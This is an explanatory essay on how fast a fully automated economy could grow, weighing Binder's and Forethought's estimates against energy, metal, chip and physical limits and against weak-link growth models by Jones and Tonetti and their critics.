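Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, the results range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. Ireland's figure of 1.14 is too high because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere, and the British data on capital appears faulty. The US figure is 0.54 with these tables and 0.61 with the detailed ones, so using broad categories seems to lower the estimate slightly.

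The agreement between countries makes it unlikely that the result comes from an oddity in the American statistics. It is weaker evidence than 16 independent confirmations would be, because these countries use much the same machines and any error in the method would affect all of them. The sample does not include China, the world's largest manufacturer.

Forethought reached a similar answer in two simpler ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year using about $5.4 trillion of capital (the published note has billions by mistake), so it takes about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Forethought's adjustments reduce this to about one year. Running plants for more hours could account for most of the difference, since nonstop operation slightly more than doubles growth in Binder's calculation.

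The other method is to calculate how long a robot would have to work to pay for another robot, which also gives about a year. The result depends almost entirely on the robot's price. At $30 an hour around the clock, a robot does about $260,000 of work a year. If it costs $260,000, it pays for itself in a year, but if it costs Binder's $30,000, it pays for itself in six weeks. The number of robots could not double every six weeks, because building and running them would also take factories, steel and electricity. And $30 an hour is what labour earns while workers are scarce, so a robot's earnings would fall as robots multiplied.

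*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* defines payback time more strictly, as the time an industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers need as well. Each industry's payback time then sets an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow. The robot comparison leaves out the suppliers, so it agrees with the other estimates partly by luck.

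Forethought is unsure how long the first doubling of the robot stock would take. Its note gives "on the order of a year" in the main text and a few years in the appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong, though people built them and could draw on the rest of the economy.

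All of these estimates assume that machines can already do the work. Binder's estimate is an upper limit on how fast an economy using 2017 methods could keep growing, however its owners arranged it. Better technology would raise that limit. The calculation is not evidence that full automation will happen, or that the owners of the machines will choose to grow at anything near the maximum rate.

Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are making a claim about technology rather than economics. This is partly right, because a forecaster who accepts full automation can no longer cite a shortage of workers as the reason for slow growth, and would have to explain why the machines would not multiply. But growth also depends on how much people save, what they want to buy and what governments permit. Any of these economic and political factors could keep it far below what is technically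 possible.

### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already consists largely of construction firms, steelworks and machine shops. The American economy mostly provides services and consumer goods, so it would have to shift toward these industries before it could reach that rate.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how long that might take. Suppose investors put a share *s* of GDP into a new, fully automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. If it needs *k* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, its output matches that of the old economy after

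t = ln(1 + gk/s)/g years.

The United States spends about 13% of GDP on structures, equipment and housing. If all of that went into the new sector, with *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, total output would double in about four and a half years. If only 0.1% of GDP went in, doubling would take twelve and a half years. That is less than three times as long for 130 times less investment, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

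Binder also modelled the change in more detail, dividing the economy into 71 industries. A computer searches for the investment plan that brings the economy to its fastest-growing mix of industries at the largest possible size. Each industry can produce only as much as its installed capital allows, and nobody's consumption may fall below today's level. In the resulting plan, machinery and metal production double within months. Among the industries that matter most for growth, electricity takes longest to double. Its output doubles in about four years, then again in about two. Because every other industry needs energy, electricity output is a reasonable measure of the size of the whole economy.

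Power generation is slow to expand because it needs a lot of capital per dollar of output and is already large compared with the industries that would have to supply that capital. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output, so even a large percentage increase in machinery production adds few power stations at first.

The two-industry example behaves the same way. Suppose it starts with equal capacity in machinery and energy, and nothing wears out. Energy capacity is then over three times what the machine makers can use, so all new machinery can go into making more machinery. The machinery industry grows at 0.97 a year for about 15 months, while energy capacity stays constant. After that, both industries have to grow together at 0.61 a year. Energy capacity first doubles after 2.4 years, and doubles again only 1.1 years later.

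The amount saved and the time needed for building change the schedule considerably. The next table shows how many years electricity output takes to double and quadruple from today's level, with plants in emergency operation.

| Largest share of GDP invested | Delay before new capital works | Years to 2 times | Years to 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
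| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

Raising investment above about 70% of GDP doesn't help, because the machinery and construction industries cannot absorb the money any faster. At an investment share of 50%, cutting building time from a year to six months brings the first doubling forward by a year and a half. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for their parts would save a few months at most, because most are in use and much of the rest is housing, which contains little that a factory needs.

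The schedule starts on the day machines can do all the work, and it assumes that investors are ready to act and robot designs are ready to build. Investors might hesitate, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow while their operators learned the job. But companies may have built much of the necessary industry by then, which would start the economy closer to the right mix of industries. The computer's plan also assumes perfect foresight, whereas real companies would bid against one another. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors compete for machinery and builders, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

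### AI-directed human labour

People could also do much of the early work under AI direction, and Forethought expects this to be the first stage of an industrial explosion. Forethought's online summary suggests that its estimated tenfold gain in physical output could come within a few years.

The tenfold figure comes from multiplying three guesses. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers in a firm produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average, so good instructions might make everyone about twice as productive. Highly productive firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the typical firm, so better management might add a factor of three. Office workers moving into manual jobs might double the workforce. Together these give a factor of twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten.

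Multiplying these factors probably overstates the gain. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers or own better machines, so the first two factors overlap, and AI advice would not provide the machines. Twice as many workers would also need equipment to use. Binder's figures suggest that running existing plants every hour of the week would only about double their output. For a tenfold increase, each machine would also have to produce about five times as much per hour, and many furnaces and presses already run close to their design speed.

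A much smaller gain could still matter, because a shortage of machine-making capacity delays the first doubling. If the two-industry economy started with twice that capacity, its energy capacity would double in 1.7 years instead of 2.4.

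## Would energy, materials or the laws of physics stop it?

An economy that doubles every year needs about twice as much ore and energy each year as it did the year before. Shortages could slow its growth by making each new factory more expensive, or stop it at some maximum size. Metal shortages would probably slow growth only a little, while giving up fossil fuels would slow it considerably. The sunlight reaching Earth and the heat given off by machines limit how much energy the economy can use, but that limit is far above today's energy use.

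### Metals

Mining companies tend to use the richest deposits first, so the ore gets poorer over time. Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% copper today. If the ore's metal content halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, and needs roughly twice the equipment. Smelting costs don't change, because the mine first concentrates its ore to a standard strength.

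*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this rule to larger economies. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would mean mining about as much again.

| Size of the economy | Copper content of the ore | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times as much |
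| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful. Increasing the copper in use tenfold would take another 7 billion tonnes, but the world's total resources, including undiscovered deposits, are estimated at only 5 to 6 billion. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains but is dispersed through ordinary rock as individual atoms, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that the extrapolation probably breaks down near that point.

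By then, manufacturers would have switched to aluminium for most wiring. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines are already made of aluminium. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, but smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing copper would increase demand for electricity.

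If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much capital, growth would slow only slightly. Binder's maximum growth rate in emergency operation, before delays, would fall from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Mining accounts for about 4% of the supply chain behind investment, and iron, the metal a fast-growing economy needs most, is plentiful.

A calculation in dollars could still miss a metal that costs little in total but is hard to replace. Dysprosium, a rare earth element, makes up 2 to 4% of the strong magnets used in high-temperature motors. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so getting enough of it could mean processing 50 to 100 times its mass in unwanted material. Magnets without rare earths store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so a robot that used them in its motors would be heavier or weaker.

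Forethought guesses that resources won't be a bottleneck, because they have never capped GDP growth. That is true of the last 250 years, but for millennia before then a shortage of farmland kept most people near subsistence. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on how that limit disappeared. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750 onward, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher. Yet rents stayed almost flat, probably because coal replaced wood and other fuels that had taken up land. Substitution can therefore remove a resource limit, though in this case it took a very long time to happen.

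### Replacing fossil fuels

An automated economy would soon need a substitute for oil. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used to date, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital. Doubling that capital would take another 500 billion barrels, plus whatever vehicles and industry burned in the meantime, for a total of 700 billion to a trillion. A second doubling would need at least another trillion, more than would be left.

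Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times today's size, and coal could support a much larger one. Companies already make liquid fuel from both, so a shortage of oil would not leave machines without fuel. But burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Binder therefore recalculated growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from a single source. Electric motors waste much less energy than combustion engines, so the model replaces each unit of fuel with a third as much electricity. The calculations use projected 2030 costs and the same assumptions as the 0.79 figure.

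| Energy source | Maximum growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 year |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Without storage, solar power would leave factories that are meant to run around the clock idle at night. Four hours of battery storage would not last the night either, as Binder concedes, so an economy relying on solar alone would grow more slowly than the last row shows. A mix of energy sources would need less storage.

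These results suggest that Binder's main estimate is somewhat high. That estimate accounts for the switch to renewable energy by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. The more detailed calculation gives only 0.45 for solar with batteries and 0.50 for nuclear. Adding the same construction delays would lower the 0.45 to roughly 0.4, so the economy would take about 1.7 years to double instead of 1.2, even if people consumed nothing.

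### Energy payback and better methods

Solar power limits how fast an economy can grow because a panel takes time to generate as much energy as was used to make it. For a present-day silicon panel at a large solar farm, this takes about a year. If an economy used all of its solar electricity to make more panels, its growth rate could be at most 1 divided by that time in years. One year therefore limits growth to a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, or a doubling about every eight months, however fast the robots work. Using any of the electricity for something else lowers the limit further. Fossil fuels largely avoid this limit because an economy has to supply only the energy for extracting and burning them, not the energy they contain.

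Better factories could speed up the rest of the economy. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the possible gains from current and past production methods. Firms without human workers would not need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and leaving these out raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, with construction delays included.

Owners would also want cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, the capital stock would grow a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of the total for most of that time. It is uncertain how far engineers could go in making equipment cheaper and shorter-lived, because the estimates for individual types of equipment came from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

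Some old production methods would become attractive again. For decades, manufacturers have replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but ties up more capital. With cheap machine labour, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. For each of 97 comparable products, Binder had a computer choose the cheapest of the methods used in five different years between 1947 and 2017. Together with the other savings, this brought the growth rate to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

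This range does not account for how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth, which Binder did not recalculate for the improved methods. In a later calculation in the series, which leaves out offices and other facilities for human workers and ignores delays, an economy running on fossil fuels could grow at 1.15 a year, but one running on today's solar panels could grow at only 0.48. Counting everything its suppliers need, solar generation takes 1.6 years to produce as much electricity as was used to build it, far longer than the equivalent time for any other industry Binder lists. Improving the steelworks would do little for growth while power generation remained so slow to expand.

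In the fourth post, Binder asks how short the payback time could become if engineers designed solar power for rapid growth. Most of the mass of today's panels helps them survive decades outdoors. Binder instead proposes a plastic film that would last one year, weigh about 100 grams per square metre and be stapled to the ground like the sheeting farmers put over crops. It would generate electricity in two thin layers of perovskite, a class of crystal that absorbs light very well. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, would supply power at night, and aluminium lines would carry electricity 1,000 kilometres.

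Binder estimates that this system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Its doubling time would be 16 days after allowing for construction delays and the energy needed to build the factories that make it. If those factories needed as much capital as today's, doubling would take about a month.

Nobody has built such a system. Perovskite panels of this type are not in mass production, and researchers have run the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. At about 100 terawatts, some five times the world's present energy use, the system would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium. At that scale, the panels alone would need some 250 million tonnes of film replaced every year.

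Doubling the power supply in weeks would not double the economy in weeks. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains.

### The dispute over chips

Every machine worker needs computing power, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. They all depend on the Dutch firm ASML for the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. One reader of Binder's first post suggested that chipmaking could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. The industry is extremely complex and has long lead times, so extra spending might not speed it up enough. A chip shortage might not appear until the fourth doubling.

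Binder, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, replied that chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even if computing is expensive. Companies could also make up for long lead times by starting more factories early. If a chip factory took three years to reach full output while the economy doubled annually, builders would have to start enough factories today for an economy eight times as large. That is affordable if chip factories are a small part of total investment. But companies would have to bet on demand three years ahead, and their equipment suppliers would have to expand before they did.

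The lead times in Binder's model are short because they cover production time and leave out order backlogs. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in production, and a new factory needs more time before most of its chips work. Binder assumes that AI could make production about three times faster. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers can wait years because there are too few transformer factories. Leaving out such backlogs is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough factories, but buyers would still face them in the early years.

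The reader asks how today's chip industry could expand, while Binder's reply mostly describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder also admits to not having studied the chip industry in detail, and grouping chipmaking with other industries in the statistics may hide a shortage. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain, Binder expects that chips could slow growth severely, though probably not for long. The reader doubts that chips would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay the first few doublings than to lower the growth rate permanently. Older types of chip would be easier to mass-produce, which could ease the shortage for robots that don't need the best chips.

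### Sunlight and waste heat

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. One per cent of that is 1,740 terawatts, or 87 times today's energy use. Energy use would take over 220 years to reach that level if it grew 2% a year, and about six and a half years if it doubled every year.

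*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now, or 11.6 doublings. That seems very high, since it is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Binder's plastic panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the world's land, which is 300 times today's use, or 8.2 doublings. Covering a tenth of the land would allow just under five doublings. A tenfold difference between estimates of the maximum changes the number of doublings by only a little more than three.

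Nuclear power would not avoid the problem, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's use of 20 terawatts averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the whole planet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the warming effect of all human activity, mostly from greenhouse gases, at about 2.7 watts per square metre. Direct heat from nuclear or fossil energy would match that if energy use grew to about 70 times today's level, which takes about six doublings. Solar power adds less heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, although dark panels absorb more than pale desert.

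Energy Central assumes energy use will grow tenfold every century. At that rate, after 400 years energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth, and the surface would be hot enough to boil water. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that point in 13 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu are probably right that physical limits allow a burst of explosive growth. But an economy that doubled every year, with energy use growing at the same rate, would reach those limits within about a decade. To keep growing on Earth after that, it would have to produce more from each unit of energy.

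### Could output double in weeks or days?

Forethought argues that an industrial explosion would accelerate until the number of robots doubled every few weeks or days. Part of the argument rests on experience curves, which track how the cost of a product falls as people make more of it. For the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. In individual industries it takes between one and ten, apart from computer chips, whose costs have fallen far faster. An investment firm estimates that robot costs halve after a single doubling, but it has not published its data. Forethought reasons that if robots become half as expensive to make, a given number of them can produce new ones twice as fast. It expects costs to halve after every one to five doublings of production.

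Suppose output doubles once a year at first, and its growth rate follows such a curve. The table shows how many doublings it would take for the doubling time to fall to one week, and how fast the economy would be growing after eight doublings, roughly when Binder's panels would cover all the land.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Doublings before output doubles weekly | Doubling time after eight doublings |
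|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.4 days |
| 3 | 17 | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 29 | 4 months |

Only the most optimistic curve brings the doubling time down to days before energy runs short. Forethought's rough calculation is more favourable, with doubling times falling below a day before the number of robots reaches the Earth's limit. The result depends on the starting point. With only a few million industrial robots today, their number could double about twenty times before they used most of the electricity that solar panels covering all the land could supply. But robot making is a tiny part of Binder's fastest-growing economy, and the steelworks and power stations that robots depend on are mature technologies with far fewer doublings left.

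An experience curve also describes how costs fell in the past without explaining why. They may have fallen because of research that would have happened anyway, and lower prices may have led people to buy and produce more. Some costs cannot keep halving. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and Binder notes that this ratio has barely changed in decades.

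Delays would also reduce how much cheaper machines speed up growth. Binder's Part 3 shows that halving the cost of capital nearly doubles growth when delays are short, but adds much less once the delay is as long as the doubling time. For example, if growth would be 1.0 a year without delays, a three-month wait before new capital enters service lowers it to about 0.8. Making the capital 100 times cheaper would then raise growth to 9.4 a year, and output would double every four weeks. Without the delay, it would double every two and a half days.

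Forethought also compares robots with animals. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Both have brains and control their movements, so Forethought takes them as evidence that complicated machines could copy themselves that quickly.

The comparison leaves out most of industry. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made from air, water and sunlight, much as von Neumann's imaginary machine floated among ready-made parts. They don't have to mine ore, smelt metal or make computer chips. Algae are a better comparison because they live on sunlight and simple chemicals, and the fastest kinds double within a couple of hours. But as Binder points out, algae cannot generate electricity, form large solid structures or send energy over long distances. Biology shows that rapid copying is physically possible, but not that a system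 able to make everything in a modern economy could copy itself so fast.

Making industry smaller might be one way to close that gap. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and estimated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and some of the tiny machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

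Forethought takes the idea much further and describes nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion. Microscopic machines would build a very wide range of structures, perhaps by putting each atom or molecule in a chosen place, which is called atomically precise manufacturing. Living cells assemble proteins this precisely, and researchers have used microscopes to move single atoms, but nobody has built a general-purpose factory that works this way. Forethought offers no design for one and no estimate of its cost.

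Binder leaves microscopic machines out of the main estimates. These machines would still have to store energy overnight, and sending power across a country would require conductors similar to conventional ones, so their energy supply would take weeks to double. Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days if the machines did all their work where they collected sunlight.

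## What could hold growth back even if machines can do most work?

If machines did 95% of the work of making more machines, people would still have to do the other 5%, and a shortage of people could limit everything else. The calculations that give a doubling every year or two assume that no such tasks remain. Many economists expect some to remain for decades, and think that having plenty of everything else could not make up for a shortage of people to do them.

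In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, the most fragile or least replaceable part of a complicated process limits the speed of the whole (Conversable Economist, 2026). Kremer named the theory after the rubber seals that became too brittle to hold in cold weather, causing the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to AI. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

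### The arithmetic of weak links

Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks that machines can take over and half on tasks that they can't, and the two groups combine with an elasticity of substitution of one half. If machines do *x* times as much of their tasks while everything else stays the same, output becomes *Y* times what it was, where

1/Y = 0.5/x + 0.5

If the machines' tasks make up half of spending, ten times as much machine work raises output by 82%, a hundred times as much raises it by 98%, and an infinite amount only doubles it. More generally, if those tasks make up a share *s* of spending, infinite productivity at them multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*), or 20 when *s* is 0.95.

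Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for any elasticity σ below one:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of spending made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
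| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer if the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs is one half. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at a third of GDP and prefer an elasticity of 0.3. On those figures, infinitely productive cognitive labour would raise output by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar gain of 19% in Jones's essay in the summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives, with cognitive labour counted as half of all inputs, which matches an elasticity of 0.2.

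These figures leave out the people whose work the machines take over. If they move to the remaining tasks, output rises further. If people initially did all the tasks and were equally good at each, the move would multiply output by up to another factor of 1/(1 − s). With an elasticity of one half, automating half the tasks would raise output fourfold instead of twofold, and automating 95% would raise it 400-fold.

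In the cognitive-labour example with an elasticity of 0.3, moving every displaced office worker into the remaining human jobs would raise the gain from 19% to about 48%. Real gains would be smaller, since some of the remaining tasks need more machines instead of more people. Reaching 48% would also require former accountants to be as good at nursing or wiring as the people already doing those jobs.

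### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, base their elasticity between tasks on two kinds of evidence. The first is published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because those estimates also capture firms moving tasks from people to machines. The second is firms' spending on computers. The share of US business income that goes to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power had become vastly cheaper. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have devoted a growing share of spending to them. But these computers helped with only some tasks, so the trend is weaker evidence about machines that could do whole jobs.

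In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is necessary, and either people or machines can do each one. Firms use whichever is cheaper. Switching to a machine brings no gain at first, because a firm switches as soon as the two cost the same. Suppose threshing a tonne of grain costs $10 by hand, and the cost by machine falls from $12 to $10. A farmer who switches at that point saves nothing. The gain comes over the following decades, as the machine's cost falls to $1 while the cost by hand hardly changes.

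Growth in total factor productivity is then the sum of two parts. One is general improvement, including people getting better at their tasks. The other is the capital share of income multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplied by the capital share, that accounts for essentially all of the growth.

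To get that estimate, they needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 tasks for each industry that people could in principle do and that the industry had always needed, such as engine assembly in car making. They also used it to estimate how far firms had automated each task, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. That means machines took over nearly 2% of the tasks that people still did each year.

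Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of later productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines would have done the same third of tasks at a cost falling towards nothing, while the other two-thirds held back output. When they applied the same hypothetical to individual industries, stopping automation in 1987, the loss was 57% of productivity growth in car making, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computers.

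The 87% figure is less certain than it looks. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with 0.5, which would mean that productivity would otherwise have fallen. The results also depend heavily on Jones and Tonetti's use of ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic" measurement. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum lead in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The general finding that growth came from using machines for more and more tasks still seems plausible, but it doesn't show how fast AI could take over the remaining tasks.

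### Two simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for new ideas that improve machines. The machines then take over more tasks in both production and research. Weak links slow this ideas feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti run the model twice, once with machines improving as they have in private business and once as they have in the computer industry.

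| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after 75 years or more | Infinite income before 2060 |

If past trends continue, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been with steady 2% growth. Jones and Tonetti also consider three cases for the last tasks: machines eventually do all of them, never do the last 3%, or come ever closer to doing all of them without getting there. The economies end up very different, but their paths look the same for the next 75 years.

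In the model, growth eventually explodes if each round of ideas and automation leads to a larger one, which happens when a particular number exceeds one. That number is 2.06 for computers and 0.95 for private business, so the slow case falls just short. By the paper's approximate formula, private business would also pass one if machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%. That would matter little for decades, though, because even with the value for computers, the weak links take about 40 years to disappear.

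*Past Automation and Future AI* is still being revised. In the February 2026 version, according to Balsinde's (2026) summary, full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries, and machines had been improving 5% a year faster than people. The table uses the late March version. By May, the slides for a talk Jones gave at Stanford showed growth in the computer case reaching 13% in 2040, up from 9.6%. The private-business figure barely moved, from 2.5% to 2.6%. The slow scenario has therefore been fairly stable since March, while the fast one depends a good deal on details.

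### When machines could do the last tasks

Binder thinks weak links hold growth back less than economists suppose. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. Binder expects that someone would probably have automated the last task too by then.

This does not contradict Jones and Tonetti's formula. If the elasticity is zero, so that every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the formula gives no gain from perfect machines, but moving the workers still multiplies output by 20. Binder's figure is therefore correct even in the harshest version of the weak-link argument, provided that the freed workers can do the remaining job. If that job needs rare skills, such as maintaining the machines that make advanced chips, most of the freed workers would be of little help. The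 figure also doesn't specify how fast output could rise. A twentyfold rise means growth of about 82% a year if it takes five years, but only 6% if it takes 50.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects to how an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper extrapolates from the past. In their model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. But a task that held back a whole economy would be enormously profitable to automate, so researchers would concentrate on it. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers companies could increase far faster than those of human workers. Finally, Jones and Tonetti fit the model to decades of data in which modern AI hardly appears, although AI might change how research itself works.

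Coey admits that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. Digital workers would relieve a shortage only in tasks that software can do, and some of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades are physical. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The point about research is stronger, because high wages do attract inventors to particular tasks, but the prospect of large profits has not made every hard problem quick to solve. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 robot-car race held by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

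The investor Peter McCluskey, on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues against a newer version of the paper, which uses an elasticity of 0.2. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks AI passed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to another. The paper's data ends between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. He expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person around 2030, whereas the paper's slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. He believes this difference in timing explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones, and that the paper's model would produce his forecast if it used his dates.

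McCluskey is right that the timing of automation matters more than the exact elasticity. The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues supports this. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. But McCluskey goes too far in claiming that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. A shortage of electricity limits output just as a shortage of electricians does, and he expects energy to be one of the remaining limits.

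### Whether the last tasks matter for making machines

Suppose kindergarten teaching is the only job that machines cannot do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, all tasks go into a single kind of output, which people either consume or turn into new machines, so a shortage of teachers slows the production of robots. In Binder's calculation it doesn't, because steelworks and machine shops buy nothing from kindergartens. Growth in Binder's calculation requires automating construction, machining and assembly, but not the work of doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

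Both could be right, since Binder measures physical output and Jones and Tonetti measure something closer to GDP. Binder's separation of industries seems more realistic for machine production, but Jones and Tonetti's single output seems a better guide to how much people would benefit.

The machine industries would also still need people, at least at first, to negotiate contracts, repair unusual faults and take responsibility when something goes wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking the machines' work as the ultimate weak link. Even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, would limit growth. Binder calculates that output could still grow a hundredfold if everyone could become an inspector. But few people can check the design of a chip factory, so the limit could come much sooner. Owners could also raise the limit by choosing to check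 less and accept more mistakes.

The economist Pascual Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if its supply has to grow for the economy to keep growing, a concept *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also discusses. Live theatre may stay human forever without being a bottleneck, but mining would be one if it still depended on human labour.

### Cost disease and consumer demand

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it ever did, while factories need fewer workers for each product. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or too few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, also occurs in schools, hospitals and care homes.

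Growth can slow down as machines improve. Once goods are as cheap as the computers in the earlier example with oranges, they make up such a small share of spending that doubling their output again adds very little to the total. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations where people always keep some tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers.

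The Baumol effect holds growth down only as long as a fixed set of jobs is left to humans, and machines may keep taking over new tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. It finds that when tasks cannot easily replace one another, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect, and the share of income going to capital rises.

Binder accepts that human services will become expensive compared with goods, and that people may want humans to keep doing some jobs, such as singing or looking after children. Neither prevents factories from multiplying, but they could reduce the reason to build them. People who have all the goods they want and would rather have a teacher's time gain little from another steelworks.

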